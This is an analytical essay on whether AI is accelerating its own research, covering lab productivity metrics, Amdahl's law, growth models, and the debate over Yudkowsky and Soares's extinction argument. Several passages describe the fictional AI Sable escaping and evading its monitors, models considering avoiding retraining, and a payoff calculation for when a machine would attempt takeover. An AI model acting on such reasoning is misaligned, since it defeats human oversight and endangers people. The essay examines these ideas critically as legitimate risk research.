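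Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know at the time whether they are making a mistake, so they can't simply hand their decisions to a model that does better only when they are wrong.

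### Who leads the research

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic used a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At level 0, AI is not involved. At level 3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction, and at level 4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above.

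Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At level 5, a system would find a problem, decide how to address it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Claude hadn't reached this level in any of the work measured. "Leads" is therefore generous, since a person still decides that a task needs doing and watches over it. The rise from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly the work changed, because a small gain in reliability can move many tasks from level 3 to level 4 at once.

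OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

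OpenAI published newer figures in November, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. These count only tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same.

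Infobae also reports that for GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, credited people with every idea they considered central. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later phases of training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

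AI now does a good deal of AI research under human direction, so Newport's doubts about step 4 hold only for research done without that direction. Step 5 depends on how much AI speeds up the research.

### Why a large share can bring a small speed-up

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI can do 80 of those hours' work ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to eight. The other 20 hours don't change, so the project now takes 28 hours and runs about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could never run more than five times faster. In general,

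overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share not automated + share automated ÷ speed-up of that share)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of working time automated | Overall speed-up if that part runs ten times faster | Most it could ever be |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The table lists shares of working time before automation, so Anthropic's 80% figure, which is a share of code, doesn't belong in it. If a hypothetical engineer spent 30% of her time writing code and AI instantly wrote 80% of that code, she would save 24% of her time and work only about 1.3 times faster.

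The 26% index doesn't measure time either, but suppose for illustration that it did. If the work Claude leads went ten times faster, the 64% or so at level 3 went one and a half times faster, and the rest didn't speed up, the work as a whole would go about 1.8 times faster.

Anthropic has already run into this limit, with human code review becoming a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code. The company still argues that AI would bring "compounding acceleration" even if it never learned to choose good research directions, because each person could steer far more work. This seems too strong. If steering takes a fixed amount of human time per project, the speed-up approaches a ceiling. It compounds only if AI keeps reducing the human time each project needs.

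In the table, increasing AI's share of research from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speed-up from ten times to a hundred. Research could therefore speed up modestly for years and then very quickly as AI takes over the last human tasks. A small speed-up today gives sceptics weak evidence that the speed-up will stay small.

The calculation assumes a fixed list of tasks, but AI changes which tasks get done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Probably nobody would have spent that long on it, so counting four years as time saved exaggerates the benefit. Leaving the fixes out would understate the benefit, because the software now works better.

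### How much faster research has become

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) strongly criticized an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, and because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

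Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code and its staff think they produce four times as much, but the company's estimate for its research as a whole is lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. These figures are consistent if coding was only part of the work and people overestimate how much AI helps them.

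METR later investigated the question for eleven weeks, with access to confidential research, interviews, and data on unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that METR found the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this share was uncertain. If we apply it to the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also said that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training.

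This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop is operating, because it measures how fast the models improve rather than how busy the staff are. But the cause is hard to determine. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared. On three measures, models that reason at length improved roughly two to three times faster than the others, while a fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers had also begun to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, so AI progress can speed up because people found a better method. METR says it is confident that the recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing used for training, which rules out one rival explanation but leaves others.

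### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

Research that runs 1.7 times faster isn't yet an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In the version of their model that they compare with data, it depends on

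strength of the loop = return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement speeds up the next. If it is below 1, the gains fade unless people add more staff or computers.

The return to research corresponds to *r* in the growth models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent improving them have both tripled each year, so they set the return at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale for comparing AI models. Their figures imply that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the productivity gains that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has made it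 around 9% more productive since coding agents appeared.

In one round of the loop, the algorithms become twice as efficient and the next model gains 4.5 points. At 9% a point, that makes research about 1.5 times as productive. But with a return of 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, so it takes about 1.33 times as long. At 15% a point, productivity would roughly double, and the next doubling of efficiency would take about as long as the last.

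Cunningham and colleagues recognise that their conclusion is fragile. The 9% comes from people's reports of their own productivity, and they think it has been rising. The return to research is also uncertain. They cite another estimate, covering the whole process of building a model, in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If we use that figure and keep the others the same, the return rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so the loop would already be strong enough. But the other figures may also have changed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

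Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI reduces the computing needed for one of them a hundredfold. The total falls by only about half, because the other process is unchanged. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the low-level programs that run on the chips are 50% efficient, perfecting them can only double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI starts to help with the remaining parts.

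They also point out that AI might become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at other things. Step 6 requires broader improvement, since an AI that has improved only at making training cheaper may be no better at deceiving people or running a business.

Smaller experiments show self-improvement more directly. Huxiu's survey counts a change as self-improvement only if the system keeps it and can use it in the next round, so thinking longer about one problem doesn't qualify. The AIDE² system worked alone for eight days and found seven improvements. Another system, ELITE, raised its score on a programming test from 60.0% to 85.6% by changing the software around its model, not the model itself. In an experiment called Self-Rewriting, a model with 27 billion internal numbers edited those numbers directly. It gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen maths problems and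 kept improving for eight rounds, but the method either failed to help smaller models or damaged them. These systems improve themselves in a limited sense, but the results don't show that the improvements made the next ones come faster, which step 5 requires.

### Computing power for experiments

Many researchers expect the shortage of computing power to slow the self-improvement loop, because even excellent researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research computing on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If a laboratory's chips are always busy running 100 experiments a week, agents that prepare experiments ten times faster won't increase that number. They can help only by choosing better experiments or reducing the computing power each one needs.

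An episode at OpenAI suggests that its chips are scarce. In August 2026, the company restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the freed chips, making up for about 85% of the decline. They evidently had plenty of other experiments to run, although those may have been less valuable.

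OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The higher figure for staff suggests that computing power limits their work more than staffing does, though the questions were hypothetical.

But good researchers get more out of the same chips. They notice a bug before it ruins a long run, try an idea on a small model first, and abandon bad ideas early. Agents' 79% success rate at monitoring training runs suggests that they already do some of this. The total supply of chips is also growing, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of about 3.3 times a year. METR found no conclusive evidence of any major obstacle that would slow the models' progress over the coming year.

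Nobody has measured how well extra research labour can replace extra computing. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt, which used changes in the relative prices of the two, was inconclusive. OpenAI's data don't settle the question either. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as researchers used Codex more, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly.

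If computing power is the limit, AI could still raise that limit by earning money to buy chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this in a larger version of their model but expect it to work more slowly than improvements to algorithms, because power stations and chip factories take time to build. Buying chips also depends on investors, who currently fund much of the laboratories' spending.

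## Must someone who predicts the outcome be able to describe the path?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. They say little about how or when today's models would become superintelligent, and defend this by arguing that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it.

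Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes a passage that distinguishes "easy calls" about the future from "hard calls". Nobody can predict which lottery numbers you will pick or which will come up, but you will almost certainly lose. Nobody can work out where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after you drop it into hot water, but the ice will melt. If AI is like this, someone could be confident of catastrophe without being able to describe the steps that lead to it, and the missing-steps objection would be much weaker.

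It's easy to predict that the ice cube will melt because thermodynamics applies whatever route the molecules take. For a 20-gram cube at 0°C in a large jug of water at 77°C, the arrangements in which the ice has melted outnumber those in which it hasn't by a factor with more than 10<sup>23</sup> digits. A lottery ticket's odds are easy to predict for a similar reason, because the draw doesn't depend on how anyone chose their numbers. In a game where you pick six numbers from 59, every ticket has the same chance of matching all six, about one in 45 million.

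Not knowing the route doesn't make the outcome more certain, though. Suppose a gambler has £100 and bets £1 at a time, at even money, against a casino with unlimited funds. Nobody can predict her sequence of wins and losses. If she wins 49% of her bets and never stops, she is certain to go broke eventually. If she wins 51%, her chance of ever going broke is about 2%. Her first hundred bets would look much the same in either case. To predict whether she will go broke, we have to know the odds on each bet.

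### What could play the part of thermodynamics?

In *Resources for Part II*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "many paths lead to the same destination". Part II of the book tells one story of how AI might kill everyone, with alternatives at several points, and they stress that it isn't a prediction. But physicists don't base their prediction that ice will melt on a few examples of how its molecules might move. A few routes that end badly can't show that nearly all routes do, especially when people who expect disaster chose them.

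A better candidate for a law appears on another page of the supplement, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*. If you play chess against the program Stockfish, you can easily predict that it will win, but you can't predict its moves, because you would have to be as good as Stockfish. Yudkowsky and Soares say the same holds for an AI that steers the real world. They say that as it gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will get what it wants.

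A huge record of games supports the prediction that a much stronger chess player will win. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 2,000 points above an opponent has odds of about 100,000 to one. But those odds assume that both players start with the same pieces. If Stockfish starts with only its king and pawns, an ordinary club player will beat it. A newly built AI would start without armies, factories or power stations of its own, and we have no record of contests between people and superintelligences from which to judge how much cleverness makes up for that.

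The regularity also doesn't specify what the AI wants, so Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument that it would want something fatal to people. And it applies only once such an AI exists. To show that somebody will build one, they rely on another easy call, which Quirk lists: if the laws of physics seem to allow something, someone will eventually do it. This rule doesn't specify when, and it fits aeroplanes and nuclear weapons better than human cloning. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about two decades later, but there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person, largely because laws and public disgust have discouraged attempts.

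In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument requires only that AI keep improving at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, and that it doesn't matter much how quickly this happens. They think AI will probably cross some threshold and then improve very fast, but say their conclusion doesn't depend on it. If they are right, their argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. It still requires AI to become general and then surpass people, which is what Newport asked them to explain.

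Their evidence for thresholds comes from human evolution. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and grew to three or four times the size gradually, yet only humans have been to the moon. They say nobody knows where the thresholds are for AI, so models might need only a similar increase in size, or they might need a new design and ten years of research. By the unofficial estimate in their notes, GPT-4 had about 1,200 times as many internal numbers as GPT-2, which is roughly five fourfold increases. Models became much more capable over that period without far surpassing people. Human evolution is some evidence that a threshold can exist, but it doesn't show whether the next fourfold increase will cross one.

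Quirk finds the book mostly persuasive but objects that the physics analogy implies the confidence appropriate to a natural law. The objection seems right. The ice cube example shows that predictions about an endpoint can be sound in general, but for AI, the rules that would have to cover every route are in dispute.

### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

Collier reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *More Was Possible*, published in the magazine Asterisk in September 2025. She worries about superintelligence herself, but thinks they left out a step that their conclusion needs. In their older writing, AI systems improve themselves until one exceeds all of humanity. The book spends only two sentences of its introduction on fast takeoff, a sharp rise from below human ability to far above it on most intellectual tasks.

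Collier thinks the argument for danger depends on a sudden jump to superintelligence because of another claim, that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, which means giving it goals that people can live with. According to the argument, this attempt will fail because engineers can't learn from their mistakes if the first one kills everyone. Collier replies that if progress is continuous, engineers can learn from a long series of weaker systems. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but she points out that it has spent a good while between the two.

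A MIRI researcher answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, which quotes an earlier version of her review that called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". The researcher denies this, arguing that an AI could have strange goals, hide its reasoning and want power whether it arrived quickly or slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their story so that the AI, called Sable, can't improve itself much until after it has defeated humanity. The researcher adds that smooth progress needn't be slow. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, an intelligence explosion comes from extending existing trends.

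He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers discover too late for a second launch. Engineers already have spacecraft and know a lot that would help them deflect it. They still get only one attempt, because failure is global and irreversible. He agrees that practice on weaker AI would help, but says it doesn't provide experience with an AI that can take over the world.

Clara Collier replied in the comments that she should have been more careful, and that her most extreme wording was inaccurate. She still held that the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first general AI and earlier systems. She agrees that building a superintelligence would carry an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she objects to the book's certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show that every current plan must fail, and she thinks gradual progress gives those plans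 a fair chance of working.

Collier also attacked the definition behind the asteroid comparison. The MIRI researcher defines the "it" in the book's title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, which makes its ability to do so true by definition. Collier says there may be a wide range of machines that outperform human experts and still can't defeat humanity, since whether one succeeds depends on what people and their own AI systems do as well as on its intelligence. The biologists she asked were very sceptical that an AI could design the biological weapons in such stories without many rounds of slow laboratory experiments.

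The two sides then argued about Sable. In the story, engineers let Sable think for sixteen hours overnight on a huge number of chips, and it works out how to escape. Collier read this as a machine that wakes up with new abilities and desires. A commenter objected that Sable mostly does what earlier models did, only better, and quoted Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that, as early as 2024, models had thought about avoiding retraining. He also corrected her claim that Sable invents a private language for reasoning, since its developers built it to reason in lists of numbers. Another commenter accepted that correction but pointed out that Sable still develops a new way of thinking that gets past its monitors. So the monitoring in the story does fail suddenly, even if the abilities behind the failure aren't new.

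Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a related complaint about the technique that makes Sable capable, in which a model gets much smarter when it runs on more chips at once. He finds the technique plausible but thinks it is an extra assumption that changes the story from many AIs improving over years to one AI suddenly becoming dangerous. He says that if Yudkowsky and Soares consider it likely, they should argue for it, because it is where they disagree with more moderate forecasters.

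Imagine a tightrope walker who successfully crosses fifty ropes, each a metre higher than the last, with a net below. She then has to cross once without a net. The MIRI researcher is right that she gets only one such crossing, even though the height increased gradually. But after fifty successes, Collier is right that it's hard to be certain she will fall, unless we have some reason to think the last rope is very different.

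There is one way that an AI could behave very differently without any jump in ability. A rope can't tell whether there is a net, but an AI might notice whether a takeover would work. Suppose a machine values a successful takeover at 100 and being caught at −10, and puts no value on doing nothing. Trying is worth it if

100 × chance of success > 10 × chance of failure

Trying to take over breaks even for the machine when the chance of success is about 9.1%. If a small improvement raises the chance from 9% to 10%, a machine that never tried before will try, so its earlier good behaviour was a poor guide to what it would do. The MIRI researcher hints at this when he says that an AI too weak to take over might avoid thoughts of doing so because they aren't useful to it.

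This partly answers Collier, because it shows that a smooth rise in ability can lead to a sudden change in behaviour. But it assumes a machine that seeks power and weighs its chances consistently, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They misbehaved openly, often without a clear reason, which gave investigators plenty to learn from. A more capable system might be more careful, but Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show that it must be before concluding that disaster is certain, not just possible.

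The pace of progress since Collier's review is also mixed evidence. In six months, models went from almost total failure on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games to a score above 60%. That leaves less time for practice than her account of predictable advances suggests, but the change was still far from overnight.

### Evidence that can't change the conclusion

Another of Collier's criticisms applies to endpoint arguments in general. In 2006, when Yudkowsky thought programmers would write minds by hand, he expected AI to have alien values. In the book, he and Soares argue for the same conclusion from the fact that developers train AI and can't read the result. Collier says the conclusion stayed the same even though the technology changed completely. The MIRI researcher denies that Yudkowsky was ever optimistic about writing the right values by hand, but accepts that the conclusion doesn't depend on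 the kind of AI.

If a law really covers every route, learning the details of one route shouldn't change the prediction. Someone who knows thermodynamics doesn't change her mind about the ice when she learns the shape of the glass. But people can test thermodynamics with other glasses, and no one can run such tests with superintelligence. The conclusion could be unaffected by evidence because it is very well supported or because its supporters would accept nothing as evidence against it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue the second in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They complain that the book they criticize, given its title, should be full of evidence and isn't. They have an interest in the matter, since critics tell them that their own AI work will destroy the world.

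In his Lawfare review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) raises three questions on which evidence could matter: how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one.

On alignment, he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely too much on analogies. They compare training to evolution, which selected for having children but produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. But no engineer supervised evolution, paused it to run tests or made changes along the way. On takeover, he says that intelligence isn't the same as power. Developers could guard their models better and use cheap AI systems to read everything a more powerful one writes. By the time a superintelligence appeared, there might also be billions of other capable agents, though Yudkowsky and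 Soares reply that those agents might side with each other against people.

Kraus's last question bears most directly on the missing steps. In the Sable story, the AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but its developers do no real safety testing, no meaningful regulation exists, and intelligence agencies blame its hacking on people. He finds this implausible because weaker AI would already have been involved in job losses, scams and attacks by then. The Hugging Face attack fits his view better than the Sable story, since investigators traced it to AI agents and read their messages. But the attack still happened, so people can notice a problem without preventing it.

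Kraus also sees no reason to expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI that can kill everyone. Without one, developers could use each generation to make the next safer. Like Collier, he concludes that the danger is unproven but still serious.

### The missing steps as a research question

Someone who worries about AI can accept that steps are missing and answer that somebody should therefore study them. Yudkowsky did this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, twelve years before the 2025 book. He wrote that very little work had dealt formally with Good's idea, and he treated the returns on reinvested intelligence as the main unknown. He went through evidence from human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs, discussed how people disagree about what each shows, and ended with a list of open questions. The paper closes the collected debate between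 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, which began in 2008, about whether general AI could rapidly improve itself. Someone who reads only the 2025 book, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, could easily miss how clearly he had described the gap.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell uses an episode from physics to warn against relaxing because there is a gap in the known path to superintelligence. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech the next morning and, on a walk in London, thought of a chain reaction in which each neutron that hits a nucleus releases more neutrons. Russell says the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in less than a day.

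"Essentially solved" overstates Szilard's progress, because he didn't know of an element that would sustain the reaction. Physicists didn't discover that uranium nuclei split until the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. Russell also chose a case in which the sceptic was wrong. By contrast, physicists worked out how fusion powers the sun in the 1930s, and no fusion power station supplies electricity yet. The story shows that something may still happen when no expert knows how to do it, but it can't show how often experts later find a way.

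The nuclear chain reaction is also an example of people studying a missing step. Szilard's idea depended on the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. Yudkowsky and Soares use this number to explain thresholds. The reaction dies out if the number is below one and runs away if it is above one. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team measured neutrons as they added each layer to their reactor and predicted when the number would pass one. AI researchers have candidates for a similar number, such as the strength of the self-improvement loop, but can't yet measure any of them well enough to make such a prediction.

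Müller and Cannon think the standard argument for existential risk is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses, but they still say the risk is worth investigating.

Some parts of the subject may be hard to investigate, though. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a machine pursued it to the extreme. They call it Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the economists' rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but ask how anyone could find out.

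An experiment would be reckless, since it would require building the superintelligent AI, and even indirect experiments may need increasingly powerful AI. The alternative is a mathematical model. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate what a useful model would need with an imagined argument about whether a rocket will reach the moon. If someone says the rocket will miss because the moon moves, a model in which the moon stands still can't settle the argument, however accurate it is otherwise.

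They apply this to a standard argument for extinction. Its premises are that people can't specify their values perfectly, that a machine with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take the world apart for resources, that people can't survive this, and that a sufficiently powerful machine can get around any restriction. A model that tests the argument therefore has to represent:

- human concerns such as happiness, without treating them as simple labelled objects
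- a world in which the machine can alter or dismantle almost anything
- the extinction of humanity as a possible outcome
- at least one way around restrictions, such as manipulating people, making copies of itself or doing something its designers didn't foresee

For a model to be useful, experts would also have to be able to find the machine's best strategy in it and prove that it was the best. They can do this for some versions of poker, but poker has no counterpart to human extinction. The real world meets all the other conditions, but it is too complex for anyone to find a strategy and prove it the best. Each condition makes a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a useful model would be too complex for rigorous analysis. Current scientific methods could therefore fail to detect the risk even if it is real.

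This worry concerns the end of the path. Those who raise it assume a machine that can optimise without limit, and leave open whether anyone could build it. They also allow that researchers might split the question into smaller parts and study those with manageable models. Questions about the steps that critics call missing, such as whether research gains compound, are easier to test than extinction itself, because people can use systems that are not yet dangerous.

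Research on the feedback loops has identified some specific things to measure. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop that improves software from one that improves chip designs and one in which robots build more chip factories. Their delays differ, since a new program can spread in hours but a factory takes years to build. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, so it is worth measuring how long each trip round the loop takes. The table lists some studies that could narrow the gaps.

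| Gap | A study that could help to fill it |
|---|---|
| Does each round of self-improvement take less time than the last? | Record how long it takes for an AI system's research idea to reach the next model, over several generations |
| Can more AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips? | Randomly give similar research teams different amounts of agent time and computing power, and compare their results |
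| Do safety methods stop working gradually or suddenly? | Fix a set of methods, apply them unchanged to every new model, and plot how often they fail |
| Do models behave differently when they could get away with something? | Compare their behaviour in sealed tests that appear to offer an escape and in tests that don't |
| Can thinking replace slow experiments? | Have models design harmless proteins, and count how many rounds of laboratory work they need compared with human teams |

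The study of safety methods would bear directly on the dispute between Collier and MIRI, because a gradual rise in failures over ten generations would support her hope of learning along the way. In the study of tempting escapes, a capable model may recognise the test, which would make reassuring results weak evidence.

### Who has to prove what

Thorstad says that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* applies the same standard to Yudkowsky and Soares, and says they offer thought experiments and unexamined premises instead of such evidence. Newport makes a similar demand when he compares superintelligence to cloned dinosaurs.

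How much evidence someone needs depends on how confident she wants to be. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is one chance in a thousand that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Evidence multiplies her odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if AI will cause a catastrophe than if it won't.

| Belief the reader wants to reach | How many times likelier the evidence must be if the claim is true |
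|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 |
| 50% | about 1,000 |
| 99% | about 100,000 |

The starting figure is only an example, and people disagree greatly about what it should be. But the same evidence could be strong enough to make a catastrophe worth studying but far too weak to justify near certainty. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. That claim needs the extraordinary evidence Thorstad asks for, and the disputes about Sable, laboratory experiments and sudden jumps show that we don't have it. Collier's claim that the risk is unacceptably high needs much less evidence.

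Defenders answer that sceptics also have something to prove. If AI keeps improving but never becomes dangerous, something must prevent the danger, and sceptics should say what and where. AI Impacts (2022) argues that humanity already shows what is physically possible, since a system made up of the best person at each task can do every task at that level. AI Impacts also says it knows of no reason to think human brains are near the limits of possible intelligence.

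This is a good answer to anyone who says that superintelligence is impossible or that progress will end at the human level. A critic who says only that the path is unexplained hasn't claimed there is a ceiling, so she doesn't have to name one. But if she also says that nobody should spend time or money on the problem, she is relying on a forecast that the problem won't matter soon, and she has to defend that forecast.

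Alexander says people usually respond to speculative disasters by waiting and asking for more evidence before changing anything important. Sometimes they justify this with a rule they don't apply elsewhere, such as requiring an exact mathematical model of when and how AI will go wrong. He thinks such demands are unreasonable but has some sympathy with the waiting. Fears of overpopulation led governments to forcibly sterilise millions of people, and the predicted disaster never came. But in early 2020, commentators called a global pandemic speculative when the coronavirus was already spreading in China, and other countries were unprepared when it arrived.

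A simple rule would be to act whenever

chance that the danger is real × harm the action would prevent if it is > cost of the action

Research easily passes this test because it costs little compared with a catastrophe. But if the harm is human extinction, almost any policy passes, however small the chance of extinction. Drastic responses to every other disaster that might end humanity also pass, even though some of those responses would conflict with each other. Before imposing a burdensome policy on everyone, a government also needs evidence that the policy would work and wouldn't do great harm itself. Research needs less evidence behind it because it is easy to stop and can change the decision about the policy.

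Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on work that could lead to superintelligence, and monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024. Collier says mainstream safety organisations think this would wreck the world economy. The MIRI researcher replies that eight such chips cost over $200,000, so few people would notice, and that giving up future gains from AI isn't the same as making people poorer. He concedes that if the next generation of AI would have been safe and very productive, the ban would leave people poorer than they could have been.

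Quirk supports stopping, whether the chance that a superintelligence would turn on people is 10%, 50% or 90%. If the choice were only whether to switch one on tomorrow, a 10% chance would surely be reason enough not to. But a ban today also has to cover research that may never lead to superintelligence, and its drawbacks depend on how long it lasts and whether other countries comply. Judging a ban therefore requires separate evidence on these points.

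Waiting for that evidence is also risky. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if AI can cross a threshold suddenly, there may be little time left once it outdoes people at everything. They therefore propose that governments unconvinced by the case for a ban at least build the means to halt AI development later, such as a system for tracking chips. They consider this fallback inadequate but worth having. It would cost much more than a research programme but much less than a halt, and a government could justify it without believing that catastrophe was likely.

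## What happens to the argument when the whole path is written out?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story of how present-day AI could become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They wrote it because, they say, very few people had even tried to describe a plausible path to superintelligence. They began with the present, kept asking what would happen next, and scrapped many drafts. They also warn that "much of this is guesswork".

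The story follows OpenBrain, an imaginary company that concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, meaning the company finds ways to get more ability from the same computing power one and a half times as quickly. By January 2027 Agent-2 has tripled the pace. It is almost as good as the top human experts at building and running experiments, but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at deciding which experiments to run, a skill researchers call taste. Agent-3 arrives in March 2027 and codes better than anyone. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed, yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI because of other bottlenecks. Later the story splits into two endings, one in which the AI wipes out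 humanity and one that is more hopeful.

### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement, covers the steps that Good compressed into one sentence. It takes a superhuman coder in March 2027 as given and divides the rest of the path into three gaps. For each gap, it estimates how long people would need to cross it without AI help and with a fixed supply of computers, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

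| Milestone and its date in the story | Assumed ability | Speed-up of algorithmic research | Basis for the speed-up | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, March 2027 | Codes as well as the company's best engineer, but 30 times faster and in many copies | 5 times | Judgement | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher, August 2027 | Does the same for all of AI research | 25 times | Small surveys, adjusted by judgement | 19 years |
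| Superintelligent AI researcher, November 2027 | Beats the best researcher by twice the margin by which the best beats the median | 250 times | Extrapolation from a small survey | 95 years |
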